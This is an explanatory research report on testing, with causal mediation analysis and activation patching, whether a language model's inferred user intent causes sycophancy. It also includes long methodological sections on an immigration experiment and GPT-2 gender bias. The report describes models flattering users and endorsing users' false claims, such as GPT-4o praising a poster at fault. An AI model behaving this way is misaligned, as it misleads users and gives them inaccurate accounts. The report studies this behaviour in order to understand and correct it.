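# Testing whether inferred user intent causally mediates sycophancy in language models

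## Background: sycophancy, user models and mediation

Sycophancy in language models is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when the facts or sound judgement don't justify it. Researchers have documented it in both commercial and openly released models, but it is harder to find out what happens inside a model when it flatters someone. One way to study this is causal mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and psychology for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

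A user writes, "A friend kept texting me last week and I ignored him. Was I wrong?" and a chatbot replies that everyone needs space sometimes and that there is nothing to feel guilty about. The model may have inferred that the user wants reassurance and provided it. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation as a hypothesis, suggesting that models underestimate how often people who ask such questions want information. Alternatively, the reply may involve no inference about the user. Kind words may often have followed confessions ending in "was I wrong?" in the model's training text, and the wording alone may be enough to produce a similar reply.

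These explanations predict the same visible behavior but call for different fixes. If a mistaken estimate of what the user wants causes the flattery, developers could correct the estimate and leave the rest of the model alone. That correction would have no effect if the wording causes the flattery directly.

"Infers" is shorthand, as Cheng and colleagues say of their word "assumptions". A network infers intent if it computes some internal quantity that varies with what the user seems to want, which does not imply thought or understanding. A language model's user model is whatever it represents about its user, including traits, beliefs and aims. Inferred intent is the part of the user model that concerns what the user is seeking, such as validation or information.

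### Social and factual sycophancy

Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, feelings or framing of a situation. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tie it to the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person tries to maintain around others. Questions such as whether a user was wrong to ignore a friend have no reference answer, so they compared models' replies with people's. Some of their material came from a Reddit forum where posters describe something they did and ask whether they were at fault. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The forum found the poster at fault, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. Across eight models, the replies cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had found fault. On open-ended requests for advice, the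 models offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for human advisers. Strangers on the internet are a rough standard of comparison, and some of that gap may not be flattery.

A model shows factual sycophancy when it endorses a false claim that it would reject if the user had not made it. A model that doesn't know the answer may agree with the user out of ignorance, so experimenters often first ask the question without the user's claim and keep only the items that the model gets right. For example, a model is sycophantic in this sense if it can subtract 12 from 18 but answers 5 after the user says 5. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that even a tentative wrong answer from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

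A model should agree with a user who is right, so agreement alone is not the fault in either case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the context makes it inappropriate.

Reassurance is a plausible explanation for social sycophancy but a less obvious one for factual sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model treats a claim in its prompt as information about the question, much as it treats a claim from any other source, and gives the user's claim more weight than the evidence warrants. On that account, the model adopts the user's mistake without seeking the user's approval.

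### The usual account of its origin

Most explanations of sycophancy start from training. Developers first train a network to continue text (pre-training), then to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Finally, they tune it towards replies that people prefer, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters choose between two replies to the same prompt, and a separate preference model learns from many such choices to score any reply. Reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot towards replies that score well.

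If raters like agreement, the scores will reward it. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which reply the human rater had picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of a reply being picked by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be picked. Ordinary users show a similar preference. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had talked to a sycophantic model rated its replies higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about.

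Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a taste of this kind grows stronger in training. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, a reply y that had probability P(y) before training has afterwards the probability

P′(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(β · r(y)),

where r(y) is the reply's score and β sets how hard training pushes. Suppose a prompt contains a user's false belief. Under a gentle push, agreement with that belief becomes more common if the agreeing replies score higher on average than the correcting ones. Under a hard push the exponential favours extreme scores, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can tip the balance even where correction does better on average.

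That result applies if the scores favour agreement, but recent measurements suggest that preference training often adds little sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Human choices also look like a weak cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one, and found gaps of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets. Many of the larger gaps came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Human preferences may still have an indirect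 effect, since larger models that had already undergone preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples in Yang and colleagues' study.

Knowing the origin of sycophancy would not settle how it works. A rater who likes a comforting reply will reward it whether the network produced it by estimating what the user wanted or by reacting to the phrase "was I wrong?". Researchers have to examine the network's computation to tell which it did.

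### What there is to look at inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. *PatchLens* presents a tool for showing these workings to people without a technical background.

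Each layer adds its output for a token to a running total called the residual stream, so information from an early layer can reach a late one without passing through the components in between. Attention heads, small units that work in parallel within a layer, move information between tokens. A head at one token can copy information from that token and earlier ones, but not from later ones. At the question mark in "Was I wrong?", the residual stream may therefore hold information from "ignored", "friend" and the rest of the message. If the network has estimated what the user wants, that estimate is somewhere in the residual stream.

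An activation in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older Meta model, consists of 5,120 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space. The simplest way to find a direction for a property is to average the activations over texts that show the property, then subtract the average over texts that lack it. Researchers often use how far a new activation lies along this direction to estimate how strongly the property is present.

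A linear probe is a linear model that finds a direction by learning to predict a label or score from activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, generated thousands of conversations in which a simulated user had a known age, gender, education or social class. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, and the best probes identified each attribute with at least 94% accuracy on conversations held back from training.

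Averages and probes only read the network. Steering changes it. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activation,

h′ = h + αw,

where h is the original activation, w the direction and α a number that the experimenter chooses. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this to ask whether agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user come from the same internal source. The two behaviours had directions nearly at right angles to each other, and steering along either one changed its own behaviour while leaving the other almost untouched. Evidence about how one sort of sycophancy works may therefore not carry over to another.

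Activation patching also changes the network, but with a value that the network itself produced. The experimenter saves an activation while the model runs on one prompt, then substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on another prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they overwrite one activation, at layer 20, with the activation from the word "Tower" in a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". In this context, that activation was enough to transfer the location. Steering, by contrast, may push an activation further than any real prompt would.

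### Splitting an effect in two

Mediation analysis starts from a diagram. In this study's diagram, the cue is the part of the prompt that the experimenter varies, such as the added sentence "I just need to hear that it's fine".

```
 cue ─────────► user model ─────────► answer
  │                                     ▲
  └─────────────────────────────────────┘
```

An arrow means that changing the item at its tail might change the item at its head. The upper route shows the reassurance explanation, in which the cue alters the user model and the user model alters the answer. The lower arrow covers every other way the cue can affect the answer, including a learned reaction to the wording. A mediator is a quantity on the upper route between the cue and the answer. Mediators in a neural network can differ greatly in size, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues,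 2024) surveys the choices, from single numbers in an activation through attention heads and whole layers to directions. Whichever mediator an experimenter picks, the residual stream carries information around it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about every component of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

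In 1992 the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised a question about causal pathways. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates it with smoking: when people quit smoking and have fewer heart attacks, what fraction of the benefit comes through a pathway that does not involve high blood pressure? Robins and Greenland proposed asking what would have happened if a person had quit but their blood pressure had somehow stayed at the value it would have had if they had kept smoking.

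The same idea applies to the chatbot, with 1 for a prompt that contains the cue and 0 for one that doesn't. M(1) is the user model's value when the cue is present, and M(0) is its value when the cue is absent. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the prompt contains the cue but the user model is held at the value it would have had without the cue. In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter measures the share of replies that flatter the user in all four combinations of prompt and user-model value.

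| Outcome | Cue in the prompt | User model set as if the cue were | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | absent | absent | 30% |
| Y(1, M(1)) | present | present | 80% |
| Y(1, M(0)) | present | absent | 50% |
| Y(0, M(1)) | absent | present | 40% |

Four effects follow by subtraction:

- The total effect is the change that the cue causes by all routes, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), here 50 percentage points.
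- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is what disappears when the cue stays in the prompt but the user model goes back to its uncued value, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), here 30 points.
- The pure direct effect (PDE) is what the cue still does with the user model held at that uncued value, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), here 20 points.
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what appears when the cue is absent and only the user model takes its cued value, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), here 10 points.

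The NIE and the PDE always add up to the total effect. The NIE and the PIE both measure the effect that passes through the user model, but they can differ, as they do here, when the user model's influence depends on what else the cue has changed (an interaction).

Papers use these names differently. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) defines the "natural indirect effect" as the effect of changing only the mediator while leaving the cue at its baseline, which is the PIE in the list above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the names as the list does.

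*A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* points out that nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in studies of people, because each person either received the cue or did not, and the mediator responded accordingly. Researchers have to estimate this crossed outcome from other data, using assumptions they cannot fully check against the data. In a language model, they can produce it by running the prompt with the cue and patching in the mediator's activation from the prompt without it. This makes mediation analysis attractive for neural networks, though the result concerns the user model only if the patched activation represents the user and nothing else.

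### Decoding, control and mediation

Discussions of user models often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The decoding claim is that a probe can decode the user's intent from the model's activations. The control claim is that changing the model's representation of that intent changes its behaviour. The mediation claim is that ordinary prompts affect the answer through this representation.

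Decoding establishes a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusals. Activations at one layer may predict that a model will refuse a request because something else, encoded at an earlier layer, produces both the activations and the refusal. A probe for reassurance-seeking has the same weakness. Users who want comfort tend to write in emotional language, so the probe could score well by detecting that language. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked internal features by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Many of the features that the probe relied on appeared to have little influence on the answer.

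Showing that a user representation controls a model's answers requires an intervention. When Chen and colleagues steered a chatbot's user representation towards low social class, it said that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before. They also trained two sets of probes, one on activations from the point where the model is about to name the user's attribute, and the other on activations from the end of the user's last message. The first set was better at reading all four attributes, but steering with the second set changed the answers more reliably, succeeding on 93% to 100% of the test questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the first. The direction that was best for reading an attribute was therefore not the best for changing the answers, even within the same model.

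Steering the user model can change a language model's behaviour even if ordinary prompts don't affect behaviour that way. Chen and colleagues steered ten layers at once, at a strength they had picked by trying a few other questions, and a real user message may never move the activations that far. Steering along a direction found by a probe may also change the tone of a reply along with the estimate of the user, so the behaviour could shift for a reason that has little to do with the user model.

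Mediation requires both that the cue moves the representation and that a movement of that size changes the answer. The invented chatbot flatters in 30% of its replies without the cue and 80% with it. Suppose strong steering towards "wants reassurance" raises the uncued figure to 90%, but resetting the representation to its uncued value, with the cue still in the prompt, lowers the cued figure only to 79%. The claim about control would be true of this model, but its NIE would be one of the 50 percentage points the cue adds, and the reassurance explanation of its ordinary flattery would be almost entirely wrong.

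## An experiment on people: what mediation analysis must assume

Researchers developed mediation analysis to study people, whose states of mind experimenters can measure but seldom set. An experiment on news and immigration shows how much researchers must therefore assume. Several of the same assumptions also matter when the mediator is an activation in a language model.

### A news story, anxiety and opinion

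Brader, Valentino and Suhay (2008), in *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?*, asked why the ethnicity of the immigrants in a news story affects what white Americans think about immigration. They surveyed 354 white, non-Latino adults, most of whom read one of four randomly assigned versions of a mock *New York Times* report. The report stressed either the costs of immigration, such as lower wages, or its benefits, such as higher tax revenue. Its photograph showed either Jose Sanchez from Mexico or Nikolai Vandinsky from Russia, and the two pictures differed only in the man's head. Another 72 of the participants read about mobile phones and car crashes instead.

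Participants then reported how anxious, worried and angry they felt about increased immigration, and the researchers added up the answers to get an anxiety score from 0 to 9. They also asked whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay the same, and offered to send Congress a message calling for less of it. When the photograph showed the Mexican man, readers of the costs version scored 1.8 points higher on anxiety than readers of the benefits version. With the Russian man, the difference was about a sixth as large and could easily have been due to chance. Stressing the costs also raised opposition to immigration more than twice as much when the immigrant was Mexican as when he was Russian.

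Brader and colleagues concluded that anxiety mediated the effect. Perceived harm from immigration, an obvious alternative, could not easily explain why a Latino face mattered, because the costs version raised perceived harm by similar amounts with either photograph.

To test the anxiety explanation, they used a method that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised in 1986. In its simplest form it consists of two regressions:

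M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

M is a person's anxiety and Y is their opposition to immigration. T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The treatment is whatever the experimenter varies, which in an experiment on a language model is the cue. β₂ is how much the story raises anxiety, and γ is how much more opposed people are for each extra point of anxiety, among readers of the same story. Their product, β₂γ, estimates the indirect effect, and β₃ estimates the direct effect. The ε terms stand for everything else that makes people differ.

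Baron and Kenny also required evidence of a total effect before inferring mediation. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that this requirement is unnecessary, because a direct effect can cancel an indirect one.

Brader and colleagues were interested in the treatment that combined bad news with a Latino photograph. In their regression for opposition to immigration, the coefficient on this combination fell from 0.49 to 0.20 when they added anxiety, but only to 0.48 when they added perceived harm instead.

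### Why randomising the story does not randomise the anxiety

Random assignment makes the readers of each version alike on average, so β₂ measures a causal effect. But γ comes from comparing anxious and calm readers of the same story, who may differ in other ways because anxiety was not randomly assigned. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the experiment in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* and gave the example of fear disposition, or how strongly a person reacts to threats in general. A fearful person may become more anxious after reading the story and may also have opposed immigration all along. In that case, γ would be positive even if anxiety never changed anyone's mind. Fear disposition would be a confounder, a common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

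The regressions also assume that the anxiety comes before the opinion. But someone may report feeling worried about immigration because they have just decided that there is too much of it.

Repeating the experiment does not remove these problems. Brader and colleagues ran a second study in which all the stories stressed costs and the immigrants were either high-skilled or low-skilled. Stories about low-skilled Latino immigrants raised anxiety, and anxiety again appeared to explain who sent messages to Congress. The stories did not significantly change policy opinions this time. A disposition to fear could produce the link between anxiety and messages in both studies.

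The regressions do not show what γ must measure for β₂γ to be a causal effect. Robins and Greenland's account of causal pathways, which Pearl extended in 2001, specifies this using potential outcomes for each person. M(t) is the anxiety a person would feel after story t, and Y(t, m) is the opinion they would hold if they read story t and their anxiety were m. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) over everyone.

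To estimate a total effect, researchers need to know what opinions the treated people would have held, on average, without the treatment, and they can estimate this from the untreated group. But they cannot observe Y(1, M(0)) in any group, which is the opinion a person would hold after the threatening story if their anxiety were what it would have been without it. Showing each person both stories would not help, because the threatening story would still make them anxious.

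Researchers can try to fill the gap by reweighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people become anxious after the threatening story and 30% after another story. Among readers of the threatening story, 90% of the anxious and 70% of the calm oppose immigration, which makes 82% overall. To estimate Y(1, M(0)), a researcher keeps the 90% and the 70% but counts the anxious as only 30% of the group:

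0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%.

The estimated NIE is 82 − 76, or 6 percentage points. The general formula is

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | T = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | T = 0),

where E means the average and the sum runs over all levels of anxiety. Researchers usually apply it separately to people with the same age, education and so on, then average the results.

This calculation uses the calm readers to estimate what the anxious readers would think if they were calm. If the anxious readers are fearful people who always opposed immigration, calming them would leave opposition at 82% and the true NIE would be zero. The percentages are compatible with both this case and the one the calculation assumes.

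### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto proved that the reweighting gives the right answer under an assumption known as sequential ignorability. It has one condition for the treatment and one for the mediator:

Treatment: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⫫ T | X = x

Mediator: Y(t′, m) ⫫ M(t) | T = t, X = x

The symbol ⫫ means "is statistically independent of", and X stands for characteristics that the researchers recorded and the treatment could not have changed. The conditions must hold for every m and x, and for every combination of t and t′, each of which can be 0 or 1.

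The treatment condition requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the story a person received is unrelated to how they would respond to any story. Random assignment guarantees this. The mediator condition requires that, among similar people who read the same story, how anxious a person became is unrelated to the opinions they would hold at any given level of anxiety. This would hold if the experiment had also assigned anxiety at random, but it did not. The reanalysis adjusted for education, age, income and gender, but not for fear disposition or political ideology.

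Because t and t′ can differ, the mediator condition also covers how a person's opinion after one story relates to their anxiety after another. The two never occur together, so no amount of data from this experiment could confirm that they are unrelated.

The proof also needs positivity, which means that every combination of treatment and mediator must be possible for every kind of person:

P(T = t | X = x) > 0 and p(M(t) = m | T = t, X = x) > 0.

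If the threatening story made every reader anxious, there would be no calm readers whose opinions a researcher could reweight.

Consistency links the potential outcomes to what happens in the experiment. A person's measured anxiety must be M(T), and their measured opinion must be Y(T, M(T)). The notation Y(t, m) also implies that opinion depends on how anxious the person is, not on what made them anxious. This matters when experimenters try to change the anxiety themselves.

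Under these assumptions, Imai and colleagues' reanalysis compared people who read the story about immigration's costs featuring a Latino immigrant with people who read any of the other three immigration stories. Reading the first story raised the probability of wanting less immigration by 0.195. Anxiety mediated 0.105 of this increase (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.170), or about 54%. The 0.105 is an NIE because it holds the story fixed at the threatening version and changes only the anxiety.

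Multiplying the regression coefficients gave 0.347, which is larger than the total effect. The researchers used a nonlinear model for the opinion question because it had a few fixed answers, and in such a model β₂γ is not the indirect effect even when sequential ignorability holds. In a linear model, the product is correct if anxiety has the same effect whichever story a person read. Adding a term κTM to the regression for Y allows that effect to vary with the story. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is then β₂γ and the NIE is β₂(γ + κ), so they differ by the interaction, β₂κ.

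### Confounders that the treatment changes

Fear disposition exists before the experiment, so researchers could measure it and include it in X. This does not work for a confounder that the story itself changes. Suppose the story convinces readers that immigrants take jobs, and this belief makes them anxious and also turns them against immigration directly. If researchers ignore the belief, it confounds the relation between anxiety and opinion.

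Measuring the belief and adjusting for it is not enough either. Y(1, M(0)) is the opinion of someone who has read the story and has the belief it produces, but whose anxiety is what it would be without the story or that belief. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how each person's belief after reading the story relates to the belief the same person would have held otherwise, and nobody is ever in both situations. Robins showed in 2003 that the problem goes away if the story's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of anxiety, but other statisticians have called this assumption "very restrictive and unrealistic".

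How serious the problem is for the immigration experiment depends on which stories are compared. Brader and colleagues tested whether bad news had a larger effect when the immigrant was Latino, and they found no clear difference of that kind in perceived harm. The reanalysis compared the story with costs and a Latino immigrant to three other stories, two of which stressed benefits. Stressing costs raised perceived harm by 13% of its scale, so the two groups probably differed in perceived harm as well as in anxiety. If perceived harm also made people anxious, the 54% figure could be wrong even if fear disposition played no part. A plea for reassurance in a prompt could cause a similar problem by changing the emotional tone of the text, which might affect both the user model and the answer.

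### How much confounding would it take?

Since the data cannot show whether sequential ignorability holds, Imai and colleagues' 2010 paper proposes a way to ask how badly it would have to fail to overturn a result. Their sensitivity analysis uses the correlation between the two error terms in the regressions,

ρ = Corr(ε₂, ε₃).

If some unmeasured trait makes people both more anxious and more opposed to immigration than the regressions predict, ρ is positive. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. The researcher assumes a series of other values and recalculates the indirect effect for each. In the linear model without an interaction, it is

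(β₂σ₁/σ₂) · [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))].

Here ρ̃ is the correlation between anxiety and opinion after controlling for the story, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of opinion and anxiety after the same adjustment. The bracket is zero when ρ equals ρ̃, meaning that unmeasured common causes account for all of that correlation.

For the immigration experiment, the 2011 reanalysis found that the indirect effect falls to zero at ρ = 0.43, and that its confidence interval includes zero once ρ exceeds 0.34. An unmeasured trait would produce a ρ of 0.43 if it explained 43% of the variation in anxiety and 43% of the variation in opinion that the regressions leave unexplained. That is a lot for fear disposition alone to explain, but the calculation applies to any combination of traits, including ideology.

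The direction of the likely confounding matters as well as its size. The 2010 paper applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a television report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free-speech issue or as a threat to public order. The public-order version appeared to reduce tolerance for the Klan by making students care more about public order, and this indirect effect disappears only at ρ = −0.68. The obvious confounder is conservatism, which tends to go with concern about public order and, in some cases, with more sympathy for the Klan. It would make ρ positive, so it could have hidden part of the effect but could not have created it. In Brader and colleagues' data, by contrast, a fearful disposition would raise both anxiety and opposition to immigration, which could create a spurious effect.

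This analysis covers only confounders that the treatment does not change, and it cannot determine the correct value of ρ. Without some limit on ρ, the linear model allows an indirect effect of any size and either sign. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) derives the range of possible indirect effects when anxiety and opinion are both yes-or-no measures and the experimenters randomise only the story. That range includes zero whatever the data, because anxiety may have changed nobody's opinion and the people who became anxious may be the ones who would have opposed immigration anyway. Such an experiment therefore cannot establish even whether anxiety raises or lowers opposition unless researchers add an assumption about the mediator.

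### Randomising the mediator as well

Researchers could randomise the anxiety too. In 2005 the psychologists Spencer, Zanna and Fong proposed a chain of two experiments. One randomises the treatment and measures its effect on the mediator, and the other randomises the mediator and measures its effect on the outcome. Each gives a sound estimate of an average causal effect, but multiplying the two averages can give the wrong indirect effect, as an invented population with two equally large groups shows.

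| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the story on anxiety, in points | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| Effect of each point of anxiety on opposition | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Effect of the story on opposition through anxiety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the averages is 2, but the true indirect effect is zero for everyone. The story makes group A anxious, but anxiety does not affect their opinions. Anxiety affects group B's opinions, but the story does not make them anxious.

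Even the sign can be wrong. Suppose each point of anxiety lowers opposition by 1 in group A and raises it by 3 in group B. The two average effects are still +2 and +1, but the story now changes opposition through anxiety by −4 in group A and 0 in group B, an average of −2. The error comes from the covariance between the two effects. If a is the story's effect on a person's anxiety and b is the effect of each point of anxiety on that person's opinion, then

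E[a · b] = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b).

Imai and colleagues (2011) construct a population of four types of people in which both average effects are +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2. Researchers who know each person's type can avoid the error by multiplying the effects within each type, but they may not have recorded the types that matter. The same problem can arise with different kinds of prompt for a language model.

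Imai and colleagues' 2013 paper describes four designs that make better use of a mediator that experimenters can influence.

| Design | What the experimenters do | What they can learn | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Randomise only the treatment in one part of the sample, and both treatment and mediator in the other | The average indirect effect, or a range for it if they do not assume away interaction | Consistency, and no interaction between treatment and mediator in any person |
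| Crossover | Give each person both treatments in turn, holding the mediator in the second round at its first-round value | The average indirect effect | Consistency, and no effect of the first round on the second |
| Parallel encouragement | Follow the parallel design, but nudge the mediator up or down instead of setting it | A range for the indirect effect, including among people who respond to the nudge | The nudge affects the outcome only through the mediator and moves nobody the wrong way |
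| Crossover encouragement | Follow the crossover design, but nudge some people, chosen at random, towards their first-round value | The average indirect effect among people who respond to the nudge, for yes-or-no measures | The same as for parallel encouragement, and no effect of the first round on the second |

In the parallel design, researchers estimate the direct effect in the part of the sample where the mediator is randomised, then subtract it from the total effect in the other part to get the indirect effect. This works only if a given change in the mediator has the same effect on each person under either treatment. The 2013 paper gives an example in which this is true on average but not for each person, and the method estimates an indirect effect of 0 when the correct value is 1.

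One of the paper's possible applications is a brain experiment that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Researchers used magnetic pulses to change activity in a region at the front of the brain while people decided whether to accept an offer. Every participant wore the apparatus and none knew whether it was active, which makes it more plausible that the pulses affected decisions only through that region. But changing the activity had less effect on decisions about fair offers than unfair ones. The treatment (the fairness of the offer) and the mediator (activity in the region) interact, so the parallel design could not give a single figure for the indirect effect.

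The crossover design comes closest to the definition of the NIE. If a person reads a neutral story and then reads the threatening one with their anxiety held at its earlier level, their second answer is Y(1, M(0)). Activation patching does the equivalent in a language model, where each run can start fresh. People, however, remember the first story, and nobody knows how to hold their anxiety at a chosen level.

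Holding a mediator at its natural value is easier in a study of hiring. In a 2004 experiment, economists sent employers invented résumés with typically white or typically African American names. Résumés with white names received more calls, and the gap was larger for better-qualified applicants, so its size depended on the qualifications the economists had invented. The 2013 paper suggests starting with the real résumés of African American applicants and changing only the names. The change in calls would then be the direct effect of perceived race, with qualifications held at their natural values among those applicants. Sending the two versions to different employers would prevent the first from influencing the response to the second.

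For anxiety, encouragement is more realistic than direct control. Psychologists often ask people to write about an event that made them feel a certain emotion, and Brader and colleagues' experiment could use this task. But writing about a fear may relieve it in some people, which would break the assumption that encouragement moves nobody's anxiety the wrong way. Participants might also infer from the task that the study is about the bad side of immigration.

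To compare the designs, Imai and colleagues simulated a population that could have produced the averages in Brader and colleagues' data. Its true NIE was 0.301. Randomising only the story left a possible range from −0.175 to 0.825. The parallel design narrowed this to between 0.090 and 0.693 without assuming there was no interaction, and parallel encouragement gave a range from 0.026 to 0.718. Both designs would have shown that anxiety increased opposition in this population, but they would have left the size of the effect very uncertain. The PIE in the same population was −0.045, so the two measures of the indirect effect can have opposite signs in a population that fits the experiment's averages.

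All these designs need an intervention that changes the outcome only through the chosen mediator. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, consider experiments on mediators a step in the right direction, but object that a manipulation rarely changes only one mediator. For example, writing about a frightening event could also make people angry. Brader and colleagues' anxiety score includes a question about anger, and when they analysed anger and anxiety separately, the stories affected both in almost the same way. They accept that the score may measure negative feeling in general. If the writing task raised both emotions and only anger changed opinions, an experiment using this score would wrongly attribute the effect to anxiety. Neither randomisation nor a larger sample solves this problem, because the task would still raise anger along with anxiety. Changing an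 activation in a language model can likewise alter more than the user model.

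## Activation patching in GPT-2: what it measures

Experimenters can overwrite an activation in a language model with any values they choose, while they can rarely set a person's anxiety to a chosen level. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this control to bring mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Its smallest version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

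### Gender bias in GPT-2

After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. The researchers measured bias as the ratio of "he" to "she", which was 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

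To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron (a single number in an activation), they ran the model on the "nurse" sentence but gave the neuron its value from the "man" sentence. They did this with 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where changing "she" to "he" changes who the pronoun probably refers to.

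Most of the effect from attention heads came from a few of them. In the smallest GPT-2, changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144. For neurons, testing them one at a time and summing the results would have missed almost all of their combined effect. Changing all the neurons at once reproduces the total effect, which was 112.3 on average, but their individual effects added up to only 4.0. Part of that gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio, since effects that multiply do not add up.

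Vig and colleagues followed Pearl in calling their measure the natural indirect effect, but this report calls it the pure indirect effect (PIE) and uses "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for a different quantity. They also compared the two quantities for attention heads and found them nearly the same. A line fitted to PIE and NIE across every head and sentence had a slope of 1.04. Later work found that this agreement depends heavily on the prompts.

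### A crossover design with no memory

Patching implements the crossover design that Imai and colleagues described for people. The run without the cue supplies M(0), and the patched run with the cue gives Y(1, M(0)). Unlike a person, the model retains nothing from the first run, because its weights don't change and the second run starts from only the second prompt. Also patching in the other direction gives all four outcomes for every pair of prompts.

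Activation patching removes most of the assumptions that the immigration experiment needed, provided the experimenter specifies the mediator completely by naming the layer, tokens and component, and overwrites all of its numbers. Fear disposition has no counterpart here because the experimenter compares runs of one network on one pair of prompts, rather than anxious readers with calm ones. Other things that the cue changes, such as the emotional tone of the text, keep their cued values in the patched run, as the definition of Y(1, M(0)) requires. The experimenter doesn't have to assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact. Consistency also holds, because the later layers compute the same output from the same numbers whether the network produced them or the experimenter inserted them.

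It matters that the mediator is an activation, because a property of the text can be hard to change on its own. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used mediation analysis to separate the effect of a question's meaning from that of its wording. Hiding the number 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" changes both. The crossed outcome would need a sentence with the wording of the hidden-number version and the meaning of the original, and no such sentence exists. The study hid a neighbouring word instead and treated the result as an approximation. Testing the reassurance explanation only by editing prompts would run into the same difficulty, because a plea for comfort cannot lose its meaning while keeping its wording.

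Activation patching still relies on some assumptions, mainly that the patched activation represents only the user and not, for example, the tone of the message as well. Overwriting only one direction within an activation carries an extra risk, because the patch can activate parts of the network that the direction does not normally affect.

The results also have to hold for prompts outside the experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the PIE of 26 attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the heads, the standard deviation across pairs was larger than the average effect. The averages were precise because there were so many pairs, but an average can still differ greatly from the effect on any one prompt. All the prompts also came from a small set of sentence templates.

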